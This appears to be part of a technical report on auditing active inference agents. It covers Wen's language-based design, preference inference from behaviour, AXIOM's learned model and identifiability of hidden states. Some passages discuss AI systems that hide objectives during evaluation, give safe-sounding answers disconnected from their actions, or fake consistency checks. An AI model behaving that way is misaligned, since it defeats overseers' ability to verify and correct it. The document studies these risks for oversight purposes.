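*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes writing the agent's working beliefs and preferences in natural language from the start, which removes the translation step. Wen, a researcher at IBM, advocates active inference, but he proposes this because he thinks that numerical tables are hard to interpret in complex environments and that preferences stored in them are no easier to read than the weights of a neural network.

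In his design the four tables become four collections of sentences, which a large language model writes and revises. His examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns on grids:

| Table | What the sentences express | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| A | What to observe if a hypothesis is true | If the pattern has diagonal symmetry, cells across the diagonal should match |
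| B | What an action changes | Rotating turns the pattern by 90 degrees and keeps its structure |
| C | What the agent should bring about | Keep the solution simple and satisfy every test case |
| D | What to assume at the start | Most puzzles use geometric transformations |

The language model then estimates free energy by reasoning in words. It makes one estimate by weighing accuracy against complexity and another by weighing the strength of the evidence against the distance between its belief and the true posterior. It repeats both analyses until they agree, and ranks plans in a similar way. Many such agents form a hierarchy in which preferences pass down from human values at the top.

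Agreement between the two analyses is a weak check. The two formulas are mathematically equal, so correct calculations would always give the same number. A language model can use this equality to write two analyses that agree without calculating anything.

A verbal description can also leave out numerical differences that change what an agent does. "The cue is usually right" could fairly describe a cue that is 90% reliable or one that is 55% reliable, but the maze agent enters the arm at 90% and rereads the cue at 55%.

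A more serious problem is that the sentences may not drive the agent's behaviour. Wen raises this objection to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training language models on written principles, warning that such models may learn to produce safe-sounding answers unconnected to what they do. His own agents run on language models, so they face the same risk. He replies that the variational mathematics of active inference offers stronger guarantees, but it's hard to see how those would apply to an agent that estimates free energy in prose.

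The design also makes replay harder, because besides the sentences, an auditor would need the exact language model, the prompt with its accumulated history, the database of past observations, actions and outcomes, and the tools and prompt templates that the agents share. All of these can change during use. Agents can also create specialised offspring with different preferences.

Wen has not built any of this, but he proposes tests on ARC that would measure how agents respond to correction, whether their preferences drift, and how human-like their reasoning reads. A convincing explanation would score well on the last measure even if it was false. He acknowledges that the claim about transparency is open to challenge, and that reasoning in language may become too complex to debug.

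### Inferring beliefs and preferences from choices

An auditor with no log and no trustworthy report can still infer an agent's parameters from its choices. Researchers in psychiatry do this with patients and call it computational phenotyping. They write a model of an agent with some parameters unknown, such as the preference for a shock. For each set of parameter values, the model gives a probability for every choice the person made, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of that set. Bayes' rule then turns the likelihoods into a posterior distribution over the values. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* points out that researchers can compare whole active inference models in the same way, because the models share their mathematics and differ only in a few specified parts.

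Wilson and colleagues propose using the method on AI systems of any kind. In their demonstration, they set the agent's beliefs by hand and work out its empowerment from them, which doesn't show that anyone can recover the beliefs. They also state that, in psychiatry, the method depends on the assumption that the model plausibly maps whatever generates the behaviour.

#### The complete class theorem

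*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) states the complete class theorem, which it credits to Wald (1947) and Brown (1981): for any pair of behaviours and preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal by Bayesian standards. Such beliefs therefore exist for any agent, so finding some that fit an agent's behaviour proves little.

That statement is a little too broad, because the theorem requires some technical conditions and covers only admissible behaviour, meaning behaviour for which no alternative does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose an agent prefers food to shocks, treats the cue as 90% reliable, and always enters the arm that the cue points away from. Going right after "left" is justified only if the agent's prior probability of food on the left is at most 0.1, and going left after "right" only if that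 same probability is at least 0.9, so no prior justifies both choices.

But an auditor who sees only behaviour doesn't know what the agent assumes about the cue. If the agent assumes the cue is wrong 90% of the time, the same behaviour becomes optimal. When the A table is unknown as well as the prior, the auditor can rationalise the agent's behaviour in even more ways.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* concludes that nobody can determine whether such a description also fits the internal dynamics. This is true for an observer who can see only behaviour, but somebody can check an artificial agent's internal dynamics by inspecting its program.

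#### Two choosers with different beliefs and the same behaviour

The ambiguity is easiest to see in an agent that simply maximises expected utility, with no information-gain term. Its value for an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Only the product of probability and utility enters the sum. If we halve the probability of a state and double every utility in it, no value changes. Two choosers in the maze show the effect:

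| | First chooser | Second chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that food is left / right | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Utility of the left arm if food is left / right | 2 / −4 | 3.6 / −0.8 |
| Utility of the right arm if food is left / right | −4 / 2 | −7.2 / 0.4 |
| Value of the left arm | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Value of the right arm | −3.4 | −3.4 |

The first chooser is nearly sure where the food is. The second has no idea, but cares much more about what happens if the food is on the left. They choose identically here, even if they choose at random with probabilities proportional to some function of these values.

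#### Preferences tied to outcomes

Active inference seems to rule out the second chooser, because it normally attaches preferences to observations. *Hierarchical Active Inference*, a theory of motivation, equates the value of an outcome with its log prior probability. Food then has the same value in either arm, so it can't be worth 3.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right.

This removes only some of the ambiguity. A belief of 0.7 that the food is on the left, with food worth 5 and a shock worth −7, also gives the left arm a value of 1.4 and the right arm −3.4. Any belief above 0.5 can give the same results with suitable values for food and shock. The restriction is also optional. The theory's worked example gives a player preferences for ending up in certain states, and a designer who defines "food in the left arm" as a separate observation makes the second chooser possible again.

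#### The information-gain term

Adding information gain settles the scale of the preferences. In a plain expected-utility agent that draws its actions at random, doubling every utility and halving the precision leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In an active inference agent, doubling the preferences makes information gain count for relatively less, which can show in its behaviour.

A single choice doesn't reveal an agent's beliefs, because agents with different beliefs and preferences can make the same choice with the same probability. For example, suppose two maze agents start at 50–50 on which arm holds the food, give the cue a log preference of 0 and draw their actions with a precision of 1. One treats the cue as 90% reliable and has log preferences of 2 for food and −4 for a shock. The other treats the cue as 70% reliable and has log preferences of about 4.64 for food and −7.36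 for a shock. After one reading of "left", both enter the left arm 82% of the time, reread the cue 17% of the time and enter the right arm 0.7% of the time.

Their other choices differ. At the start, the first agent reads the cue in 49.5% of trials and the second in 51.5%, and an auditor would need about 2,700 trials for this gap to reach two standard errors. After two readings of "left" in a row, the first agent enters the left arm 88% of the time and the second 96%. An auditor who can arrange many different situations can therefore tell these two agents apart, but this comparison assumes that the auditor already knows the decision rule, the precision and the starting belief.

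It also assumed that the auditor sees what the agent sees. This is usually true in a psychology experiment, because the researcher chooses the cue, but an outsider watching a deployed agent may see only its movements. After one reading, the first maze agent enters each arm about 41.5% of the time, averaged over what the cue showed. An agent that ignored the cue and chose between the arms at random could produce the same figures. An auditor using inverse planning under partial observation therefore has to infer the agent's evidence as well as its beliefs and preferences, unless somebody kept the sensor log.

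#### When the decision rule is unknown

An agent's preferences are harder to infer from its behaviour if the auditor doesn't know how the agent makes decisions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. The paper treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into actions. It proves that behaviour alone can't determine the pair, even if the agent is observed in more environments.

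The pairs of planner and reward that fit the behaviour can include one whose reward is the exact opposite of the true reward. The maze agent competently seeks food and avoids shocks, but its behaviour fits equally well with an agent that prefers shocks and always picks the plan that is worst by its own preferences.

The second, perverse description in the maze example needs little more than two extra minus signs, though most people would dismiss it as absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simple explanations can't be relied on to exclude such descriptions, including some that would lead to very bad results if we acted on them. They conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions, for instance about what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observation can supply.

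A blog post about the paper, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. Either theory will do for prediction, but the choice between descriptions of an agent's preferences matters if somebody plans to act on it. A helper who adopted the wrong description of the maze agent would bring it shocks.

This problem is less severe for an agent known to minimise expected free energy, because the auditor then knows its planner. But the auditor has to learn that from the code, because behaviour that looks like active inference isn't enough to establish it.

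### Claims that behavioural tests can't support

Regulators increasingly ask for evidence about the internals of AI systems, but most available tests examine their outputs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that these tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout an evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Running more tests of the same kind may not reveal a difference.

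The paper claims less than its title suggests. It accepts behavioural evidence that a capability is present, and for bounds on bias or robustness. It uses the term *fragile assurance* only for safety claims that an independent party can't reproducibly check or that go beyond what their evidence can support, though such claims may still be true.

To show that the problem is widespread, they compare 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments with the access that outside evaluators normally get. The two do not fully match in any of their seven main cases. This comparison is weaker than the logical argument, because the ratings involve judgement and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text.

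Seth and Sankarapu argue that aviation and medicine can rely on tests, without proof that no hidden fault exists, because engineers there know the main ways in which things fail and physics or chemistry limits the conditions. For AI models, they propose adding evidence from inside the model, for example from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. In one result they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. An independent verifier would rerun such tests in a secure computing environment so that the developer could keep the model's weights secret. They concede that a probe might give the same result every time and still miss what matters for safety.

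Active inference agents with readable tables are easier to audit because an auditor can see preferences that the tests don't trigger. Suppose someone adds a log preference of +10 for the sound of a lock opening to the maze agent's C table, and no test maze contains a lock. The agent still passes every test, but an auditor who reads the C table finds the entry in a minute.

The same disposition could also come from another table. If the A table falsely predicts food behind every lock, an agent with ordinary preferences will open locks, and an auditor who read only C would not find the cause. Beliefs can substitute for preferences inside the agent, just as they can in an observer's explanation of its behaviour, so the auditor has to read all the tables together.

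## What happens to the meaning of internal states when the model is learned

To find a preference for the sound of a lock, an auditor has to know which row of the C table stands for that sound. If a person wrote the table, that person knows. When an agent learns its own hidden states, its tables still have rows and columns, but nobody has decided what they stand for.

Designers can get a generative model in three ways. They can write it by hand, as with the maze agent. They can supply structured parts, such as objects and simple motions, and let the agent infer how many of each it needs. Or they can train a neural network, in which case the hidden state is a list of numbers with no assigned meaning.

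| Source of the model | What the designer fixes | What the data fix | How an inspector learns what a hidden state means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | The states, and often every entry | At most the entries | By checking the label against the sensors and motors |
| Grown from structured parts | The kinds of part and their mathematical form | How many parts there are, and their parameters | From the design for some states, by investigation for others |
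| Trained as a neural network | The network's layout and the training objective | Everything else | By experiment |

An agent can learn the entries of a hand-written table without its states losing much of their meaning. When the maze agent's cue broke, its tally lowered its estimate of the cue's reliability from 90% to 55%, but the state "food on the left" kept its meaning because the entries for the arms still linked that state to finding food by going left. If the agent had started from a blank table and learned every entry, nothing would have tied that state to the left arm.

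### Learning which hidden states exist

An agent may have to learn the current values of its hidden states, the parameters that link them, and the model's structure, meaning which hidden variables exist and which ones influence others. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that update their states after every observation, their parameters after a small batch of observations, and their structure after a larger batch. Structure is the hardest to learn because the number of possible causal networks grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. There are 25 possible networks for three variables, 29,281 for five, and about $4 \times 10^{18}$ for ten.

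No agent can score them all, so one approach is to let a model grow and then simplify it. Bayesian model reduction makes the simplifying cheap. It compares the agent's original prior $P$ with a simpler prior $P'$, using only the posterior that the agent has already calculated:

$$\frac{P'(d)}{P(d)} = \mathbb{E}_{P(\eta|d)}\left[\frac{P'(\eta)}{P(\eta)}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the data and $\eta$ stands for everything unknown. If the ratio is above 1, the data favour the simpler prior.

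Suppose the maze agent's original prior makes the cue equally likely to be 90% reliable or useless, meaning that it points at random. Seven of ten readings then turn out correct, which raises the probability that the cue is useless to 0.67. The simpler prior gives a useless cue probability 1. The ratio of the simpler prior to the original is $1/0.5 = 2$ if the cue is useless and 0 if it works, so the average ratio is $0.67 \times 2 = 1.34$.

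A rule that accepts every improvement would therefore delete the possibility that the cue works. An inspector would find a simpler model with no trace of that hypothesis, even though it still had a probability of one in three. Da Costa and colleagues advise using the method only after the agent has collected enough data, which reduces this risk.

They also point out that several structures can have the same likelihood even with unlimited data, and recommend that an agent keep more than one. That is sensible for the agent, but it gives an inspector several models to read. An agent that commits to one structure is easier to inspect, but the inspector can't see the alternatives that would have fitted equally well.

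### How AXIOM builds a model of a game

AXIOM (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) is an agent developed at VERSES that grows its model from structured parts. It plays simple video games from the pixels on the screen, without a neural network. It consists of four mixture models. A mixture model treats each piece of data as a member of one of several clusters, each with its own probability distribution.

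1. The slot mixture model finds objects. It describes each pixel by its colour and position and assigns it to a slot. The slot's average gives an object's colour and position, and its spread gives the object's width and height.
2. The identity mixture model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so what AXIOM learns about one object carries over to others of the same type.
3. The transition mixture model holds a library of simple motions that all objects share. Each motion is a linear rule, $x_{t+1} = Dx_t + b$, and one rule might describe a ball in free flight while another describes a paddle moving left.
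4. The recurrent mixture model predicts which motion an object will follow next and what reward will arrive. It uses the object's type and position, its distance from the nearest other object, and the player's action.

AXIOM represents a bounce as two linear motions and a switch between them, and it learns to predict the switch when the ball comes close to the paddle.

All four models grow by the same rule. AXIOM scores each new piece of data under every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if the best score falls below a threshold (unless it has reached a fixed maximum):

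$$\max_c \ell_c < \ln p_0(y) + \ln \alpha$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the expected log probability density of the data $y$ under cluster $c$, $p_0$ is its density under an empty cluster, and $\alpha$ is a number the designer sets. Suppose $p_0(y)$ is 0.01 and the best existing cluster has an $\ell_c$ of −8. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the threshold is −6.9 and AXIOM creates a new cluster. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the threshold is −9.2 and AXIOM assigns the data to the existing cluster. So if an inspector counts five types of object in the agent's model, that number depends partly on the designer's choice of $\alpha$.

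Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries to merge clusters in the recurrent model. It keeps mergers that lower the expected free energy of its predictions about reward and motion, and undoes the rest. Merging lets it generalise from single events. For example, after losing points when the ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, it can merge those events into one cluster that also covers the places in between. Without merging, AXIOM scores much lower in some games, falling from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

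AXIOM has no hand-written C table. It receives a reward from the game, as a reinforcement-learning agent does, and chooses plans by the reward it predicts and the information it expects to gain about its recurrent model. To find out what AXIOM is trying to achieve, an inspector has to identify which learned clusters predict reward.

### Scores on ten games

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents that are known for learning from little data. DreamerV3 learns a neural model of its world, and BBF learns without one. Each agent had 10,000 steps in each of ten games. The scores are total rewards, averaged over ten runs:

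| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM has the highest average in six games, ties for the highest in two and comes last in Cross and Drive. These figures contradict the paper's claim that AXIOM does at least as well as both rivals in every game. AXIOM is clearly ahead in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, but its leads in Bounce and Impact are small compared with the variation between runs.

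The games suit AXIOM because Heins and colleagues designed them for this comparison, with single-coloured objects that move smoothly and interact only occasionally, as the four mixture models assume. They acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions and leave harder games such as Atari and Minecraft to future work.

The information-gain term, which distinguishes active inference from plain reward-seeking, did not clearly help AXIOM. The agent's average score was higher without it in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. The AXIOM paper explains that the term can draw the agent towards situations that are informative but lose points.

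AXIOM uses between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, against 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Even 300,000 numbers are too many for a person to read. The tutorial version of the maze has only 319, and reading those is already tedious. AXIOM also compares between 64 and 512 imagined futures before each move. If it compared 512 futures of 32 steps each, the length in Heins and colleagues' example, an auditor could face more than 16,000 predicted frames for a single action.

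#### The outside validation report

*Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025) repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 and obtained similar scores. AXIOM again scored far higher in Gold and Hunt. DreamerV3 scored higher in Cross and Drive, and this time also in Impact (204 to 188).

They call their work an independent validation but do not name who commissioned it, and VERSES hosts the report on its own website. Deshpande and Chauhan worked for Soothsayer Analytics, a consultancy, while the report lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES. According to a June 2025 headline on MarketBeat, an investor website, VERSES had signed Soothsayer as the first reseller of its main product, Genius.

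These ties are a reason for caution, although the report includes results unfavourable to AXIOM. The report is useful evidence that someone else could run the code and get the published scores. It covers reward, speed and the number of steps needed to learn, but does not test interpretability.

### The evidence that AXIOM is interpretable

Heins and colleagues support their claim of interpretability mainly by explaining the design and showing pictures from one game, Impact. One picture shows a future that AXIOM predicted, and a viewer can recognise the objects by their colours and positions. Another shows where on the screen AXIOM predicts gains or losses of points, with a cluster of losses along the bottom, where the player misses the ball. They also plot the number of active clusters in Explode, which drops sharply as AXIOM merges them, and argue that this simplification makes its decisions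 transparent.

The claim is strongest for position, colour and size. The designers fixed the mathematical link between those features and the pixels, and AXIOM can't change it during learning. If the number for an object's horizontal position goes up, the predicted object moves across the screen. An inspector can rely on that in every game. It is less certain that each slot corresponds to a whole object. A two-coloured object, which these games don't contain, might well take up two slots.

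AXIOM learns its types, motions and reward clusters, so an observer needs more evidence to establish what they mean. A name such as "ball in free flight" is a person's description of a linear rule, and another motion might follow the same rule. The map of expected losses shows what AXIOM predicts, but not why it made a particular move. To explain the move, an observer would need the scores of the competing plans, as in the hand-written maze.

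The main text reports no test on people, such as asking players to predict AXIOM's next move from the pictures. It also reports no experiment in which someone changed an internal number and checked whether AXIOM then behaved as the number's label implies.

In the nearest thing to such an experiment, Heins and colleagues changed the colour or shape of every object halfway through the game. AXIOM still assigned reshaped objects to the right types, but it created new types for recoloured ones and had to relearn how they behaved, so its performance dipped and then recovered. An inspector who had labelled one type "the ball" would have been misled, because the recoloured ball no longer belonged to it. Each type seems to stand for objects that look alike, with colour counting for more than shape.

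They then used this reading to restore AXIOM's performance, by having it identify the recoloured objects by shape alone and matching them to their old types. This repair is better evidence than the pictures, because it could have failed if they had misunderstood what the type variable did. The same kind of test could show whether the motions and reward clusters mean what they appear to mean in the pictures.

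### Beliefs as vectors in a neural network

Deep active inference agents replace the tables with neural networks. Mazzaglia and colleagues survey these agents and explain that networks can handle camera images and continuous movements that would need impossibly large tables. The networks also save time by amortising inference, which means the agent trains a network to map each observation to a belief in one pass instead of searching for the best belief each time.

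That belief is still a probability distribution, but typically one over a vector of numbers. An agent might store an average and a variance for each of 32 numbers, and the design doesn't specify that any particular one represents a door. Training rewards the network for explaining its observations and supporting good actions. The network can do both while spreading information about the door across many numbers, or while combining it with information about the lighting in the room.

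An auditor can still read some of the calculation. The agent computes a free energy for its beliefs and an expected free energy for each plan, and the auditor can separate the expected free energy into preference and information gain. A log might show that the agent chose one plan because its expected information gain was 0.4 nats higher than the next plan's. This is more than many neural networks provide. An auditor could use it to tell whether the agent was exploring or pursuing a preferred outcome, but not what the information was about.

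So the argument that every variable in an active inference agent has a defined role still holds for a deep agent, because its vector plays the role of a belief. In the maze, the observer could also say what the belief was about, because someone had written the A table to represent food and arms.

When the model is learned, an agent's preferences can remain easier to interpret than its beliefs. If the designer defines the preferences over observations that a person understands, such as a battery reading, they stay readable however the network arranges its hidden states. Preferences defined over the hidden states are as hard to interpret as the agent's beliefs.

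### Different hidden states that fit the same data

Whether enough data would lead a learned model to the right hidden states depends on whether those states are identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from harmless relabelling.

Relabelling is the mildest case. Suppose an agent learns the maze from records of many trials, using two hidden states called 1 and 2. Two training runs could end like this:

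| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| State in which the left arm holds food | 1 | 2 |
| Probability that the cue reads "left" in state 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the cue reads "left" in state 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a "left" cue and food on the left | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both models give every observation the same probability, so no record of the maze can be used to choose between them. An inspector can work out from the table which state is which, but has to do it again after each training run. Ten interchangeable states can appear in more than 3.6 million orders. AXIOM's types and motions are interchangeable in the same way, so a label an inspector worked out for one copy of the agent may be wrong for another.

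Rotation does more damage because it mixes meanings. Suppose an object's horizontal position $x$ and its brightness $y$ vary independently, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. A network could store these two numbers instead:

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$u$ and $v$ are also independent and have the same Gaussian distribution as $x$ and $y$. If the image-generating part of the network first turns $u$ and $v$ back into $x$ and $y$, it produces the same images with the same probabilities. The model fits perfectly, but neither $u$ nor $v$ represents position alone, so an inspector who raises $u$ sees the object move to the right and get brighter at once.

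Nonlinear transformations can mix the variables further. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) note in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that nobody can recover independent hidden variables from an arbitrary nonlinear mixture without additional structure. Locatello and colleagues showed the corresponding limit in 2019 for unsupervised disentanglement, the attempt to learn separate factors such as position and colour from unlabelled data. Recovering the variables therefore requires assumptions about the world or the model. AXIOM makes one by tying each slot to a position on the screen.

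Unlike a system that learns from a fixed set of images, an agent can act to tell two models apart. Two of the hand-written maze models, one with the food's location as its hidden state and the other with the cue's direction, make the same predictions as long as the agent reads the cue only once. If it reads the cue twice, the first model predicts that the readings will match 82% of the time and the second predicts that they will always match, so a few dozen trials would be enough to show which model is right.

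The agent has to try the second reading, though. Researchers are working on agents that choose their actions partly to decide between candidate structures. De Vries describes this work but says nobody has yet shown how to build this kind of action selection into the message-passing software he recommends. Actions can't help with relabelling, and they help with a rotation only if they affect the mixed variables differently.

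### Conditions under which a network recovers the true variables

Klindt and colleagues prove that a training method called LeJEPA recovers the world's hidden variables under certain conditions. LeJEPA learns hidden states without labels, as an active inference agent with a learned model must, although it isn't a form of active inference. It trains a network to give similar representations to related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. It also pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution, which stops the network from giving every observation the same representation.

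The theorem requires all of the following:

- The hidden variables are independent of one another, and each has a Gaussian distribution that stays the same over time.
- Each variable changes by the rule $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is independent Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one moment and the next.
- The representation has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables.
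- Training reaches the best possible value of its objective, with the representation exactly Gaussian. The result concerns the full distribution of data, so it doesn't say how many examples a real network would need.

The representation is then $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The observations must also contain enough information to determine the hidden variables, since otherwise no network could reach that optimum.

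The proof works because nonlinear distortions are harder to predict from one moment to the next. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a linear function of a hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 between related observations. The correlation is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for a purely quadratic distortion and about 0.73 for a cubic one. Training maximizes this correlation, and any nonlinear component lowers it, so only a linear map reaches 0.9. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. They checked the proofs by computer, assuming some standard results.

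The experiments support the theorem where its conditions hold. In simulated worlds with up to 2,048 hidden variables, a linear function of the representation explained more than 99.9% of the variation in the true variables. When the network had fewer dimensions than the world had variables, it kept some directions and lost the rest.

They also trained networks on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. The true joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the representation when they varied at random in the way the theorem requires, and at most about 50% when a trained policy controlled the arm. Both cases used the same kind of arm and images, but a goal-directed arm visits some positions far more often than others and violates several of the theorem's conditions at once.

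This is awkward for active inference, because an agent that acts on its preferences produces the second kind of data. Its drive for information might make it explore more widely, but it would explore where its own model is uncertain, which needn't resemble the random movement in the theorem. Designers could train the representation on random movements before giving the agent its preferences.

Even with perfect recovery, an inspector has to undo a rotation before interpreting the individual numbers. An inspector who knows the true joint angles in enough images can do this by fitting a linear map from the representation to the angles. Those angles have to come from outside the agent, from a person or another sensor.

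Klindt and colleagues prove that the remaining rotation doesn't make an agent plan any worse if its costs don't depend on direction, as when it only has to stay near the centre. But a designer who wants to keep the first joint still, and doesn't care about the second, can't simply penalise the first learned variable. That variable may mix both joints, in which case the agent would follow a different preference from the one the designer intended.

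### Scale, tools and the closure of VERSES

Most of the evidence for agents that are both learned and readable comes from small environments. De Vries admits that the engineering case is largely unvalidated, and that applies to his own proposals too. His 2026 paper sketches a team of football-playing robots but does not compare a working system with existing methods.

He attributes part of the problem to tools. He considers RxInfer the most mature open-source platform for building these agents, but says it still lacks the robustness, documentation and support that engineers expect from production software. Few engineers combine the necessary knowledge of probability, factor graphs (the diagrams of linked calculations that RxInfer uses) and real-time systems. Most people in the field come from neuroscience, philosophy and mathematical physics.

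VERSES was the most prominent attempt among these sources to turn the research into a business. In January 2026 it cut about half its workforce to reduce costs and improve its cash position (VERSES AI, *VERSES® Restructures to Focus on Core Target Market*, 2026). In April it licensed Genius and AXIOM to another company for an initial $350,000 and at least $125,000 a quarter (VERSES AI, *Prodigii Licenses VERSES® Technology*, 2026).

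On 18 June, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development and look for other business opportunities, after reviewing its operations and market opportunities. By July, it had lost its chief financial officer and interim chief executive, and warned that it might not find a deal that would let it continue operating.

The closure isn't evidence that the method fails, because a company can run out of money even when its method is sound. None of the events of 2026 tested whether AXIOM's hidden states mean what its developers think they mean.

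VERSES researchers wrote both the fullest argument for transparency and the AXIOM paper, but since the closure the company can no longer fund the work needed to collect the missing evidence. Heins and colleagues published the code for both AXIOM and its games, so another group could change the internal states one at a time and check whether the agent behaves as expected from their labels.

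## Whether minimising free energy implies having a model inside

AXIOM and the deep active inference agents have hidden states because their designers built them in. The free-energy principle also covers systems that nobody designed, such as bacteria and brains. If the principle implied that every such system contains a model of its surroundings, an inspector could assume that any trained network has one and would only have to find it.

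### The argument in four steps

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) present the argument in two steps in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, but it is easier to check when split into four.

1. **Steady state.** A set of quantities $x$ changes by the rule $\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega$, where $\omega$ is random noise. In the long run, the probability of finding the system in each state settles into a fixed distribution $p(x)$. The average motion then has the form $f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\nabla \Im(x)$, where $\Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$ is the surprise. The $\Gamma$ part pulls the system towards probable states, while noise scatters it. The $Q$ part, called solenoidal flow, circulates among states of equal probability.
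2. **Markov blanket.** The quantities divide into an outside $\eta$, an inside $\mu$ and a blanket $b$ between them. Once the blanket is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside: $p(\eta,\mu|b) = p(\eta|b)\,p(\mu|b)$. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the inside doesn't directly influence, and active states, which the outside doesn't directly influence.
3. **A map from inside to outside.** For each blanket value, the inside has an average $\hat\mu_b$ and the outside has an average $\hat\eta_b$. If each inside average goes with only one outside average, a function $\sigma$ links them: $\sigma(\hat\mu_b) = \hat\eta_b$.
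4. **A reading as belief.** An observer can treat the inside average as a record of a probability distribution over the outside, centred on $\sigma(\hat\mu_b)$. The inside then changes as though it were updating this belief to lower its free energy.

The first three steps state conditions that a system may or may not meet. The fourth adds an interpretation.

### Three numbers and four springs

Suppose that the outside, blanket and inside are one number each, with a joint Gaussian distribution centred on zero and this precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix):

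$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros in the corners make the inside and outside independent given the blanket, so the blanket condition holds. Given $b$, the inside and outside each have an average of $b/2$ and a variance of 1/2. Because their averages are always equal, the map $\sigma$ is the identity, and the inside "tracks" the outside. Without conditioning on the blanket, the correlation between them is 1/3.

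Now read the inside value $\mu$ as the belief that the outside is near $\mu$, with variance 1/2. The free energy of this belief is

$$F = -\ln p(b) + (\mu - b/2)^2$$

The simplest motion with this steady state has no circulation and $\Gamma = 1$. The inside then moves on average at the rate $-2(\mu - b/2)$, which is the downhill slope of $F$. So all four steps hold, and the inside moves as if it were doing Bayesian inference about the outside.

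A row of beads does the same. Put three beads between two walls, join them with four identical springs, and let a thick, warm liquid jostle them. In suitable units, the energy stored in the springs is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\eta^2 + (b-\eta)^2 + (\mu-b)^2 + \mu^2\big]$$

Multiplying this out gives the surprise for the matrix above, apart from a constant. The third bead lowers its free energy because two springs pull on it. Unlike the beads, living things are out of equilibrium, but adding circulation wouldn't change the distribution or the map.

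The principle isn't empty, because a system can fail its conditions. If we cut the spring between the blanket and the inside, the inside averages zero wherever the outside is, and no map exists. But a system that meets the conditions may be only two things coupled through a third, as the beads are here, so meeting them is no reason to expect a likelihood table inside.

### Objections to the derivation

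#### A gap between mechanical and statistical boundaries

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, went through Friston's 2013 derivation line by line. They found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature. The mechanical definition requires that the inside and outside never act on each other directly, while the other is the statistical definition in step 2. They proved by counterexample that neither implies the other.

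Their first counterexample has four variables, one each for the outside, sensory, active and inside states. Each decays towards zero and is affected by the others with a coefficient of −2/3, except where the mechanical definition forbids it. The outside and inside don't directly affect each other, but the entry linking them in the precision matrix is −12/85 instead of zero. They therefore have a correlation of about 0.15 even when the sensory and active values are given. This correlation remains because the blanket's past states affected both sides, and its present state doesn't record those past states.

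In the second, the outside and inside do act on each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08. The effects cancel, so there is a statistical blanket but no mechanical one.

In reply to an earlier version of the critique, Friston and colleagues accepted that the two definitions are independent and said that the principle applies only where both hold. They also admitted that early papers hadn't made this explicit, and that Friston's long treatment of the theory, *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), had not been peer reviewed and contained at least one technical error. This narrower scope saves the argument, but an inspector can no longer assume that the principle applies to a system just because it has a physical boundary.

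#### A belief that can be arbitrarily wrong

Biehl and colleagues also disputed the step from free energy to belief. According to the "free energy lemma" in the 2013 paper, the motion of the inside and active states can always be written as descent on a free energy for some belief $q(\eta|\mu)$. Biehl and colleagues found systems that meet both blanket definitions but have no such belief. Where one does exist, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior.

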